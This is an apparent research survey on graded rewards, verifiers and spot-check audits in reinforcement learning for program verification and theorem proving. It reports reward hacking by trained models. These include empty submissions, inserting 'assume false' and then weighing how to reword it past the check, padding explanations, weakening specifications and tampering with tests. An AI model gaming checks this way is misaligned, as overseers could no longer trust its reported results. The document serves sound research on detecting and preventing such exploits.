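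The count gives every formula the same weight, regardless of what it is meant to prevent. One formula forbids a right turn while a car approaches from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. Another requires only that the controller always choose one of the four actions, which nearly any controller does. A controller loses one point for breaking either. The formulas also overlap. Three others forbid turning right in front of a car from the left, at least in some situations, so a controller that does this can lose four points, while one that turns into the pedestrian may lose only one.

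A car that never moves satisfies 12 of the 15 formulas (80%), because only three require it to set off eventually. Standing still can't explain an average above 90%, but it would score higher than the untrained model's average controller. In one left-turn example, the original answer had the car wait for oncoming traffic even after the left-turn light had turned green, and it broke one formula. The fine-tuned answer omitted this precaution and satisfied all 15.

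### Scoring proof obligations

A programming task usually comes as a single specification, so there may be little to count at that level, but the proof obligations split the task into smaller parts. *Re:Form* (2025) notes that Dafny gives feedback on what went wrong when a proof fails, and Ma and colleagues compute their reward from this feedback.

The models are trained on two tasks. In code generation, the model receives a specification and writes both the program and the proof annotations, such as loop invariants. In annotation repair, it receives a correct program without its annotations and has to restore the proof. In both tasks, the model has up to 20 turns in which it can run the verifier, execute the program and submit candidates. The best submission from each episode is kept.

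Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five categories and weight them differently for the two tasks:

| Category | What has to hold | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | The method's guarantees when it returns | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Preconditions | What a caller must establish before a call | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety | No index out of range, division by zero and the like | 0.50 | 0.25 |
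| Invariants | Facts that loops or objects must preserve | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Termination | Loops and recursive calls come to an end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For each category $c$, let $N_c$ be the number of obligations that the task requires, $e_c$ the number of failures that the verifier reports, and $w_c$ the weight. The share of obligations met in that category is $r_c = \max(0, N_c - e_c)/N_c$, and the obligation ratio is the weighted average

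$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

taken over the categories with $N_c > 0$. A program that does not compile produces no list of failed obligations, so the environment sets its ratio to 0.

The environment fixes the numbers $N_c$ before the episode starts. For code generation, it runs the verifier on the specification with the program removed and records how many obligations of each kind stay open. If the count came from the submitted program, the model could raise its ratio by adding obligations that are easy to prove. The loop invariant `true` always holds, for example, but it earns no reward because the model's own annotations do not enter $N_c$.

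Suppose a code-generation task has three postconditions, two safety conditions, two invariants and one termination condition. Since the model's loop invariants do not count, these two must come from the specification, for example as facts that an object has to preserve. If one postcondition and one invariant fail,

$$\Omega = \frac{1.0\cdot\frac{2}{3} + 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot\frac{1}{2} + 0.25\cdot 1}{1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25} = \frac{1.54}{2.0} \approx 0.77.$$

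If two postconditions fail and everything else holds, the ratio is 0.67. A plain count would give six out of eight, or 0.75, in both cases.

The weights matter because some obligations are much easier than others. Ma and colleagues report that with equal weights, a program that compiled but had no proved postcondition scored about as well as one whose postcondition was proved for a simple case. GRPO would then not have reinforced the second program more than the first.

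Even with these weights, the ratio can rank a wrong program above a correct one. The method `Find` is again an example. A program that always returns the array's length passes the first two of its three postconditions. The correct loop without its invariants passes at most the second, because Dafny has little to use in its proof after a loop beyond the invariants and the exit condition.

Ma and colleagues reduce this problem with a second model, which they train on annotation repair and then freeze. During code generation, the second model removes the annotations from each submission and writes its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score. If the second model finds the missing invariants for the correct `Find`, that program gets full marks, but no annotations can make the wrong one verify. In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes, the agent's own version failed and the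 second model's version passed.

Annotation repair allows a finer score because each task comes with a reference proof. The environment inserts every annotation from that proof into the candidate at its original place, and the verifier checks whether the candidate's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. These inserted annotations are hidden from the model and count as additional obligations.

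A probe inserted as another loop invariant would help to prove itself, because a verifier checking that a loop preserves one invariant may assume all of that loop's invariants at the start of each iteration. When the researchers inserted probes this way, candidates with deliberately empty invariants passed most of them. The pass rate fell to about a third of that when the probes were inserted as separate assertions. The environment also drops every probe that the verifier can prove without any annotations, which removes about two thirds of the probes on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. Most DafnyBench repair tasks are left with no probes, and code generation never uses them.

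### Ordering honest and dishonest attempts

The obligation ratio rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so the full score also needs penalties for cheating. The integrity check consists of a specification check, for changed clauses, and a proof check, for unproved assumptions. Ma and colleagues combine them with the ratio as

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{integrity check failed}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof check failed}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified, integrity intact}],$$

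where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula and a separate penalty for submitting nothing produce this order:

| Result of the episode | Score |
|---|---|
| The program verifies and passes the integrity check | 2 to 3 |
| An honest attempt fails to verify | 0 to 1 |
| The program changes its specification | −1 to 0 |
| The model submits nothing | −1.5 |
| The program assumes what it had to prove | −2 or less |

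The bonus of 2 changes how GRPO treats partial proofs when a group contains a success. Take four attempts with obligation ratios of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, of which only the first verifies. Without the bonus, their advantages are about 1.13, 0.60, −0.20 and −1.53, so the update also makes the failed attempt with a ratio of 0.8 more probable. With the bonus, the scores are 3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.68, −0.24, −0.50 and −0.94, so the update makes both partial proofs less probable. If the group contained only the three failed attempts, both partial proofs would have positive advantages.

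Without the penalty for submitting nothing, a model would lose little by never submitting, because many early submissions score close to 0. Ma and colleagues saw the share of episodes without a submission rise over the first twenty steps of training.

Models do try the shortcuts. In one episode, a model submitted an almost empty file, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing left to prove. The specification check detected that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. In another, the task was to write a method that returns a natural number $z$ with $x < z^2 < y$ whenever $y - x > 2$, which is impossible for $x = 4$ and $y = 8$. The model worked this out and inserted `assume false`, from which the verifier can prove anything. Dafny reported success, but the submission scored −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would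 get past the check.

The integrity check is weaker on proofs than on specifications. The specification check has an exact target, whereas the proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs and can miss one that isn't on the list. Untrained models failed the integrity check in 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on model size. For the largest model, this share fell to nearly zero during training, so it had almost stopped using the shortcuts that the check can detect.

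Ma and colleagues also tried this score with a critic, but the share of held-out programs that verified fell as the training reward rose. The critic learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to recognise from the surface of a program, and missed the finer differences in the obligation ratio. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic.

### Results on held-out programs

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench, Ma and colleagues compared their score with a binary reward and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the reference solutions. The binary run used the same environment and number of training steps, and it also rejected programs that failed the integrity check. The table gives the share of held-out tasks on which the final submission passed both the verifier and the integrity check:

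| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded score | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The held-out sets are small, with 124 tasks for code generation and 129 for annotation repair. In code generation, the model trained with the graded score solved about 116 tasks, and the one trained with the binary reward solved about 88. In annotation repair, the two were only about two tasks apart, so there is no good evidence that partial credit helped there. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than no training. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains finished proofs but no examples of how to continue after a failed attempt.

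The specialist accounts for only part of the graded run's advantage in code generation, since that run still reached 88.7% without it. The binary run also had a specialist, trained with the binary reward, and the two specialists were almost equally good at annotation repair. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the main policy learned.

It is less clear why the gain is so uneven. Ma and colleagues point to groups in which every attempt fails. But the untrained model succeeds at almost the same rate on both tasks, so the average success rate can't explain why partial credit helped on one and hardly at all on the other. In code generation, failures may cluster more on particular problems, or the partial scores may be more informative.

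All the trained figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the checkpoint with the highest held-out rate. They evaluated every five steps, and the main runs lasted between 110 and 185 steps, so each figure is the best of roughly 20 to 40 measurements on the same tasks. At a true rate of 71%, chance alone moves a single measurement on 124 tasks by about four percentage points, so the best of many will usually be too high. They selected the baselines the same way, so the gap of 22.5 points is more reliable than the 93.5% figure.

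The tests on other benchmarks avoid this problem, since the researchers took the checkpoints they had already chosen and ran them unchanged. The three suites are versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming tasks, for different verifiers:

| Suite | Code generation, before and after | Annotation repair, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | 67.9% → 92.4% | 54.5% → 70.0% |
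| HumanEval-Nagini (Python) | 40.7% → 54.4% | 23.1% → 36.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus (Rust) | 17.2% → 36.6% | 9.5% → 13.1% |

The gains on the Dafny suite and the code-generation gain on the Verus suite are statistically significant at the 5% level. The Nagini gains fall just short, and the gain in Verus annotation repair could easily be chance. The Verus code-generation gain is the most interesting, because that checkpoint had trained only on Dafny.

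Some of the improvement has little to do with proofs. Before training, the model ended 2% to 13% of these episodes without submitting anything, and after training this never happened. On the Nagini suite, the share of code-generation turns that the environment could not parse as a valid action fell from 27.6% to 7.8%. A model that always submits a readable program will pass more often even if it is no better at finding invariants.

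The second training benchmark, SWE-Proof, contains Nagini models of the behaviour that fixes to real Python projects should produce. Annotation repair is much harder there, and the 35-billion-parameter model solved only 3.1% of held-out tasks before training and 68.8% after training with the graded score. Nearly every submission failed early in training, so almost all of the signal at that stage came from partial credit. In code generation, the solve rate rose from 56.3% to 100% on 109 held-out tasks. These proofs are about the Nagini models of the fixes, and Ma and colleagues tested separately whether the agent could repair the repositories themselves.

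### When a high ratio is far from a proof

A program can have an obligation ratio of 1.0 and still fail to verify. In one published episode, the model had to restore the proof of a method that decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Dafny rejected the model's first three submissions, which scored 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0.

Between the second and the third, the model proved nothing new. It added an assertion after the loop stating that the loop's counter equals the number of occurrences in the whole array. Dafny could not prove the assertion and reported the failure. But like most verifiers of this kind, it assumes an assertion is true when checking everything after it. The postcondition follows from the assertion, so Dafny no longer reported an error for the postcondition. The assertion was not among the obligations counted in advance, so its failure did not lower the ratio.

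On the fourth attempt, the model added the step Dafny had been missing, that the part of the array up to position `i` is the whole array once `i` equals its length. The program then verified. In a second episode with the same method, the model reached 1.0 on its second submission but never found the step. It made 18 submissions over 21 turns, mostly rewording the same assertion. According to Ma and colleagues, trained policies most often fail by running out of turns like this.

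The ratio can also be too low for a nearly complete proof. In a SWE-Proof task about renaming database tables, the first submission scored 1.0 although Nagini rejected it over a permission to change a list. The second, which contained an expression that Nagini cannot translate, scored 0. The model replaced only that expression, and Nagini verified the third submission.

These cases all arise because the ratio counts failures, and the number of failures depends on where the verifier gets stuck. A single open obligation may need one more line or an idea that the model does not have. If the program is wrong, like the `Find` that always returns the array's length, the obligation is false and no annotation will close it.

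Partial credit also can't replace the ability to finish a proof occasionally. On annotation repair in SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues trained four smaller models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with the same score as the reward. None ever solved more than 3.4% of the held-out tasks, and extending the 14-billion-parameter model's training to 120 steps did not help. The 35-billion-parameter model also started at about 3%, so one can't tell from the starting rate alone whether training will work.

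### Binary outcomes and many problems in mathematics

Researchers who train models to prove theorems face the same shortage of successes. AlphaProof, one of the best-known systems, handles it without partial credit (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). It works in Lean, a proof assistant in which a user builds a proof step by step with commands called tactics. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the finished proof.

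AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic until it completes the proof or runs out of time. A short proof therefore has a higher return than a long one, so the reward is not just 0 or 1. But an unfinished proof gets no credit for the parts that work. If a proof splits into two subgoals that need three and seven more tactics, the return at that point is −7, the value for the longer branch, because both subgoals must be proved.

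AlphaProof instead trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model produced by translating about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and its network learned from the attempts that succeeded. With so many statements of different difficulty, some are likely to be within reach at every stage of training. The translations do not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

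AlphaProof can create easier steps towards a single hard problem by generating variants of it, such as simplifications and generalisations, and training on them before it returns to the original. Hubert and colleagues report that this raised the share of solved problems by 15 percentage points on two competition benchmarks, compared with a long search using the already trained network. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system reached the score of a silver medallist.

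The approach takes a lot of computing power. The main training phase took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The main runs by Ma and colleagues took about a week on 32 graphics processors.

Later provers have performed better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. These results don't show whether binary or graded rewards work better, because the systems also differ in their search methods, tools and underlying models.

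Provers also differ in how they are trained. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes GRPO training on complete Lean proofs, with a reward based on the compiler's feedback. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) divides the field into systems that reward only the outcome and systems that also reward the process, and places DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in the second group.

Partial credit is probably more worthwhile when fewer problems are available. Ma and colleagues had 626 DafnyBench tasks for training in code generation, while AlphaProof had 80 million statements. With only 626 tasks, skipping every one that the model can't yet solve would waste much of the training set.

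Generating millions of specifications automatically would make partial credit less important, but many of them would be faulty. AlphaProof can learn from a false statement by disproving it, but a code-generation model cannot respond to an impossible specification in the same way. In the impossible task about square numbers, the model could satisfy the verifier only by cheating. A training environment with generated specifications would need to accept a proof that no program can meet the specification, and reward it like a solution.

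## Testing the verifier for exploitable errors before and during training

An impossible specification is easy to notice during training because no honest attempt passes. When a specification is too weak, attempts pass and the reward rises, so the training curve looks the same as it would if the model were learning the task. Engineers can look for this problem before training by running the verifier on outputs whose quality they already know.

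Suppose there are three candidate programs for `Find`. Program A searches the array correctly and includes the loop invariants that Dafny needs. Program B is the same search without the invariants. Program C is wrong and always returns the array's length. A designer would rank A above B and B above C. If the specification lacks its third postcondition, Dafny accepts A and C and rejects B. The reward then correctly ranks A above B, but it ties A with C and wrongly ranks C above B.

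The selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the worse output higher, with ties counted as half. Here it is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, the same as choosing at random. With the third postcondition restored, Dafny accepts only A. B and C remain tied, and the selection error falls to 0.17.

Whether the verifier overrates or underrates programs also matters. If the designer values the three programs at 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak specification overrates them by 0.17 on average, and the complete one underrates them by 0.17. An error that shifts every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change the GRPO update, because GRPO compares each output's score with the group's mean. The selection error measures mistakes in ranking, which do affect the update.

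### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

On most tasks nobody can compute the true quality of every output, so it is hard to test whether these two numbers predict anything about training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute that quality. The task uses executable authorization policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls. A policy checks ten features of each call, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. Each feature has only a few possible values, so a computer can work through all 124,416 contexts.

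The model in training must explain a policy's decision by citing the features responsible for it. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. An exact verifier lists every minimal sufficient set and compares the explanation with them. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation covers. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

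Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven verifiers with one fault each. The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons. The sufficiency proxy checks whether the cited features are enough to force the decision, but does not penalise irrelevant ones. The recall-only verifier measures recall but not precision. The other four misread citations at random, treat similar features as one, work from a policy with a missing rule, or use a language model to read the explanations.

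Suppose a decision has a single minimal set of three features. An explanation that cites two of them and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and a true score of 0.8. An explanation that cites all three along with five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and a true score of 0.55. The sufficiency proxy wrongly ranks the second explanation higher, giving it full marks and the first one less, because two of the three features don't force the decision.

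To measure selection error, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality for 60 contexts, from faithful to padded to plainly wrong. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, against each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every output without influencing the training. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs:

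| Verifier | Selection error | Direction of error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | upwards | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | upwards | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | upwards | 0.692 |
| 5% random misreading | 0.043 | downwards | 0.821 |
| 15% random misreading | 0.143 | downwards | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random misreading | 0.308 | downwards | 0.641 |
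| Similar features merged | 0.030 | slightly upwards | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | downwards | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as reader | 0.090 | downwards | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and the average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught this.

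The outcome-only verifier had by far the highest selection error but did slightly less harm. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so all outputs in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update at all. Engineers therefore need a second measurement, from a short pilot run, of how often the rewards within a group differ. In this first set of runs, the true score lost compared with exact training was roughly

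$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of steps that produce an update, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for verifiers that err upwards and 0.77 for those that err downwards. An overrating verifier can reward a bad habit that the model is able to learn, whereas an underrating one mostly wastes good outputs.

Among the verifiers with a missing rule, the most serious omission changed the decision in 10.1% of all contexts. The ranking of explanations was still almost intact, with a selection error of only 0.042, and training with this kind of verifier did no measurable harm. But an auditor who used the verifier with that omission to determine which calls the policy blocks would be misled in a tenth of all contexts. A low selection error therefore supports training with a verifier but does not show that its verdicts are reliable evidence.

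The evidence for prediction is weaker than the table suggests. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula and measured the language-model reader's selection error after the first set of runs had finished. They had expected the model to exploit this reader because the reader overrated outputs at the start of training.

They then repeated the experiment with new software, a second small model and several other variations. In ten further runs with the sufficiency proxy, the true score always ended below that of exact training, but the gap was larger than twice its standard error in only seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. Based on the first set of runs, a verifier with $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$ that errs upwards would lower the true score by 0.22, but based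 on the second, it would lower it by 0.07. The test can be used to identify a dangerous verifier, but not yet to estimate the size of the damage.

The model's starting skill also mattered. The sufficiency proxy caused almost no loss when the second model began at a true score of 0.672, but a loss of 0.087 when it began at 0.764. A flaw may therefore look harmless only because the model is too weak to exploit it, and no model in these experiments had more than about four billion parameters.

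Even an exact score can fail to reveal padding. In a test on real authorization policies not used in training, the model that had learned to pad had the highest average true score of all the trained versions, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, which lowers the score only slightly on policies where many features matter. Its low precision, 0.702, showed only when the researchers reported precision separately.

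### Weak specifications under real program verifiers

With a program verifier such as Dafny, the exploitable weakness usually lies in the specification. In Tan's experiments, the specification was part of the task and the model wrote the program. Verified reward jumped to 58.1% with specifications derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Tan found the exploitation only by analysing that run's results.

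After removing the underspecified and exploitable tasks, Tan trained a model that could revise its program in response to the verifier's feedback, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in their tasks and training method, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first gain was spurious. But a pass on the filtered tasks is better evidence that the model wrote the intended program. Checking a few deliberately wrong programs against each original specification could have exposed some of the weak specifications before any training.

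In *Re:Form*, the model receives a Dafny program and writes its specification, and the verifier checks whether the program satisfies it. A specification that requires almost nothing is the easiest to satisfy. When the reward depended only on compiling and verifying, the share of verified outputs rose, but the specifications kept getting weaker as the models dropped clauses that Dafny could not prove and kept trivial ones.

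The remedy was a subset reward, which compares the model's specification with a reference for the same program. Let $P$ stand for the preconditions and $Q$ for the postconditions. The model earns the reward if Dafny can prove both

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{model}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{model}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first formula requires the model's specification to permit every input that the reference permits. The second requires its guarantees on those inputs to be at least as strong as the reference's. For `Find`, a specification that allows only non-empty arrays fails the first check, and one without the third postcondition fails the second. The program must still satisfy the specification, because a postcondition of `false` implies anything and so would pass the second check.

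Adding the subset reward slightly lowered the share of verified outputs but stopped the decline in strength. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the reference specifications, and the only automatic check was that the program satisfied them. If a reference requires only that the output be as long as the input, a generated specification that requires nothing more will receive the full subset reward.

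At least some references were incomplete in this way. In a published example, a program multiplies every number in a list by a factor that depends on a setting. The trained model's specification gave the value of every element in the output, but the reference did not. The model did well here, but a much weaker specification would also have passed the comparison with this reference. Comparing specifications with a reference can prevent the model from writing trivial ones only to the extent that the reference is strong.

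### A verifier that training apparently did not exploit

A policy doesn't always exploit its verifier. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to refute false mathematical statements. They created most of the difficulty by dropping a condition from a true theorem. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" is true, but it becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is an even prime.

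The model answers with a single line of Python that describes the counterexample. A small program written for that statement then checks that the answer meets each remaining condition and violates the conclusion. These programs are not provers; a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote them, and they contain shortcuts that would be incorrect in general but can still give the right result on the answers that occur.

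To look for exploitation, one of the researchers manually judged 177 decisions by the checking programs. Of the 101 answers the programs had accepted, 99 were valid counterexamples, and of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were invalid. Zouak and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to fool the checks.

This is encouraging, but two mistakes in a sample of only 101 acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The reviewer was also one of the paper's authors. The reviewed answers came from held-out statements, and each statement has its own checking program, so the model could have exploited a flaw in a training program without the review revealing it.

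The task itself probably helped, because the model can't change the statement or leave out conditions, and an incorrect answer has to pass several independent tests. In *Re:Form*, by contrast, the model wrote the specification that determined how hard verification would be to pass.

An accurate verifier can still produce a reward with unwanted effects. Zouak and colleagues compared an outcome-only reward with one that gave partial credit, and both raised the success rate on the reference run from 30% to 50%. They then tested whether the models would recognise 347 true theorems as true. With the same kind of prompt as in training, the model trained on outcomes did so 65% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with partial credit.

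Every statement in training was false, so training gave neither model an incentive to learn when a theorem is true. The partial-credit reward made this worse, because an answer that met all the conditions without refuting the conclusion still earned 0.35 out of 1, while giving up incurred a penalty of 0.3. The models were therefore rewarded for offering apparent counterexamples even when these were wrong.

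### What the training record cannot reveal

Testing a verifier before training covers only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Once training begins, engineers have far more data, including every prompt, output, verdict and update. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that these data alone can't reveal errors the verifier accepted.

Suppose a method has to return a position at which $x$ occurs in an array. One program returns the first such position and another returns the last. The customer wanted one of the two, but nobody recorded which, so the specification allows either and the verifier accepts both programs.

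The policy initially writes the first-position program 20% of the time, the last-position program 40% of the time, and a program that the verifier rejects the other 40%. Moya and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the policy has one adjustable parameter for each possible output. If training follows the gradient of the acceptance rate, the three shares eventually reach about 10%, 89% and 1%. Both accepted programs earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more common one more often.

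The acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 99%. The share of correct programs has risen from 40% to 89% if the customer wanted the last position, but has fallen from 20% to 10% if the customer wanted the first. The prompts, programs, verdicts and updates are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can establish whether training helped or did harm.

The general proof works the same way. It compares two training runs with the same starting weights and random choices, each under a different account of which outputs are correct. The accounts can be any two, as long as neither calls a rejected output correct. Both runs begin with the same prompt and produce the same output, so the verifier gives the same verdict and the weights receive the same update. The next step therefore starts from identical weights, and so on until the end of training.

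If two runs produce the same record, a monitor that reads only that record must raise an alarm in both or in neither. If every accepted output is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other, the monitor's chance of detecting the errors equals its chance of raising a false alarm.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help if the record doesn't show which ones. In the search example, one of the two accepted programs is wrong whether the customer wanted the first position or the last. A monitor that has to pick the wrong program from the record alone will be mistaken at least half the time in one of these two cases. Attempts to correct the training have the same problem. Any adjustment that makes the last-position program rarer removes errors if the customer wanted the first position, but removes correct programs if the customer wanted the last.

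Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This limits how much the policy can change, whether or not the change is an improvement. If training has made the policy more accurate than the original model, the penalty pulls it back towards making more errors.

The proof assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training and that the record contains no other information about correctness. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, which program verifiers don't do. But dropping this assumption only increases the number of accounts that fit the verdicts, so the result still holds.

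Finally, both accounts have to be possible given what people know about the task. If the customer's request mentions the first position, anyone who reads it can rule out one account and find the wrong programs. Monitoring can therefore work, but it needs some knowledge of the task beyond the verdicts, which can come from outputs of known quality, reference specifications or human reviewers.

Moya and colleagues also tested how much harm such errors can do. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. To make it easy to exploit, they included a hint in each prompt in which only the last two digits were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

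The researchers then added spot checks, also called audits, which apply a stronger check to selected training outputs. Their method uses the incorrect outputs that the verifier accepted and the spot checks caught to estimate which change to the weights would make such errors more likely. It removes the part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate, then moves the weights in the direction opposite to the rest. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so the probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

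With spot checks on every accepted answer, 97.2% of the answers to test prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when the checks covered a quarter of accepted answers. The theoretical guarantee assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and checks that cover every accepted error, so the experiment is the only evidence that partial checking works in ordinary training.

### Where to spend a limited number of spot checks

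If strong checks take too many resources to run on every output, engineers have to choose which outputs get them and which get only a weaker check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for GRPO, training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems and another small model on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles solved in code. In both, a model can pass the weaker check by interfering with the test procedure or altering the problem. The strong check runs the real tests or compares the answer with the original puzzle, which tests the output more fully but does not prove it correct.

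GRPO reinforces a pass more strongly when passes in its group are rare. With $K$ outputs in a group, of which $k$ pass, Li and colleagues calculate the advantage of each pass as

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

In a group of 16, a wrong output that the verifier accepts has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only output that passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. Catching the error when no other output passes therefore prevents much stronger reinforcement than catching it when many do.

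Their rule is therefore to check the groups with the fewest passes first. Suppose four groups have 2, 5, 8 and 15 passes, 30 in total, and the budget is a third of these, or ten checks. The rule checks all seven passes in the first two groups, then checks the whole third group with probability 3/8, so the expected number of checks is ten. Because the budget is a share of all passes, the number of checks falls if errors disappear and fewer outputs pass.

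Engineers also have to decide how to score the errors they catch. Giving a caught error the same reward as an ordinary failure often has too little effect. In the LeetCode environment, a pass earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group contains four accepted errors and twelve failures. If the caught errors also receive 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no influence on the update. Li and colleagues instead give each caught error $2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. The advantage of each error then changes from 1.68 to −1.68, so the update makes it less likely.

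To test the rule, they began training from a point where about a quarter of the outputs were accepted errors. Each method below could check a third of the passes on LeetCode and used the penalty of −2.5. The ranges cover three runs:

| Which passes the strong check examined | Accepted errors in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53.4% |
| Individual outputs chosen at random | 45.6% to 55.8% |
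| Whole groups chosen at random | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | close to 0% |

The rule removed nearly all accepted errors within about ten steps. It used about half as many checks as either random method because the number of passes fell. On new problems, at most 0.3% of outputs from models trained with the rule were accepted errors, compared with 49% to 62% after random checks of whole groups. The models didn't become measurably better at solving these problems, though a single comparison on Countdown-Code showed 5.3 percentage points more correct answers than after random group checks.

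The rule depended on the heavier penalty. When caught errors received only the reward for a failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step left accepted errors at 46.4% of outputs, compared with 42.5% for eight random groups. With the penalty of −2.5, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes reduced the rate to 0.04%.

The rate of accepted errors can also understate the problem, because some outputs solve the task correctly but still interfere with the test procedure. These outputs count as correct, but a policy that keeps producing them can exploit the check on the next problem it can't solve. Late in training, at most 0.4% of outputs interfered in this way under the rule, compared with at least 84% after random group checks.

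Another approach is to check outputs at random and scale up the correction so that it is right on average. If each passing output has a 28% chance of being checked, the change to a caught error's reward is divided by 0.28. Li and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, along with a version that corrects the advantages of whole groups. Both suppressed accepted errors, but the models' accuracy on new puzzles was 6 to 12 points lower than with the rule.

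On average, these methods produce the same update as checking every pass, and a model trained with every pass checked did about as well as the rule, so the methods' target does not explain the loss. The loss seems to come from random variation in the corrections and from where the checks fall. When Li and colleagues kept the scaled correction but checked groups with few passes more often, most of the loss disappeared, although they tried this only once.

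They also adapted the weight correction by Moya and colleagues for comparison. The original version ruined the policy within one step when they trained all the weights of a three-billion-parameter model, so the good result on the digit task may not carry over to other settings without changes.

Checking too few passes can make the correction fail, not just slow it down. On LeetCode, a budget of 20% of the passes kept late errors below 0.3% in two runs, but with 10% they ended at 40% and 45%. The few corrected groups could not outweigh the rewards for unchecked errors. Tripling the strength of the corrections made the 10% budget work, though this was tested in only one run.

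Engineers can estimate in advance whether a checking plan will work. Li and colleagues had the starting model answer about 1,000 prompts, then calculated the total advantage that accepted errors would still have after the planned checks. If the total was negative, they predicted that errors would disappear. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it beforehand. The size of the total was less useful than its sign, since a plan designed to make the total more negative did worse in training than the simple rule. The calculation requires strong checks on the whole sample, which take extra resources.

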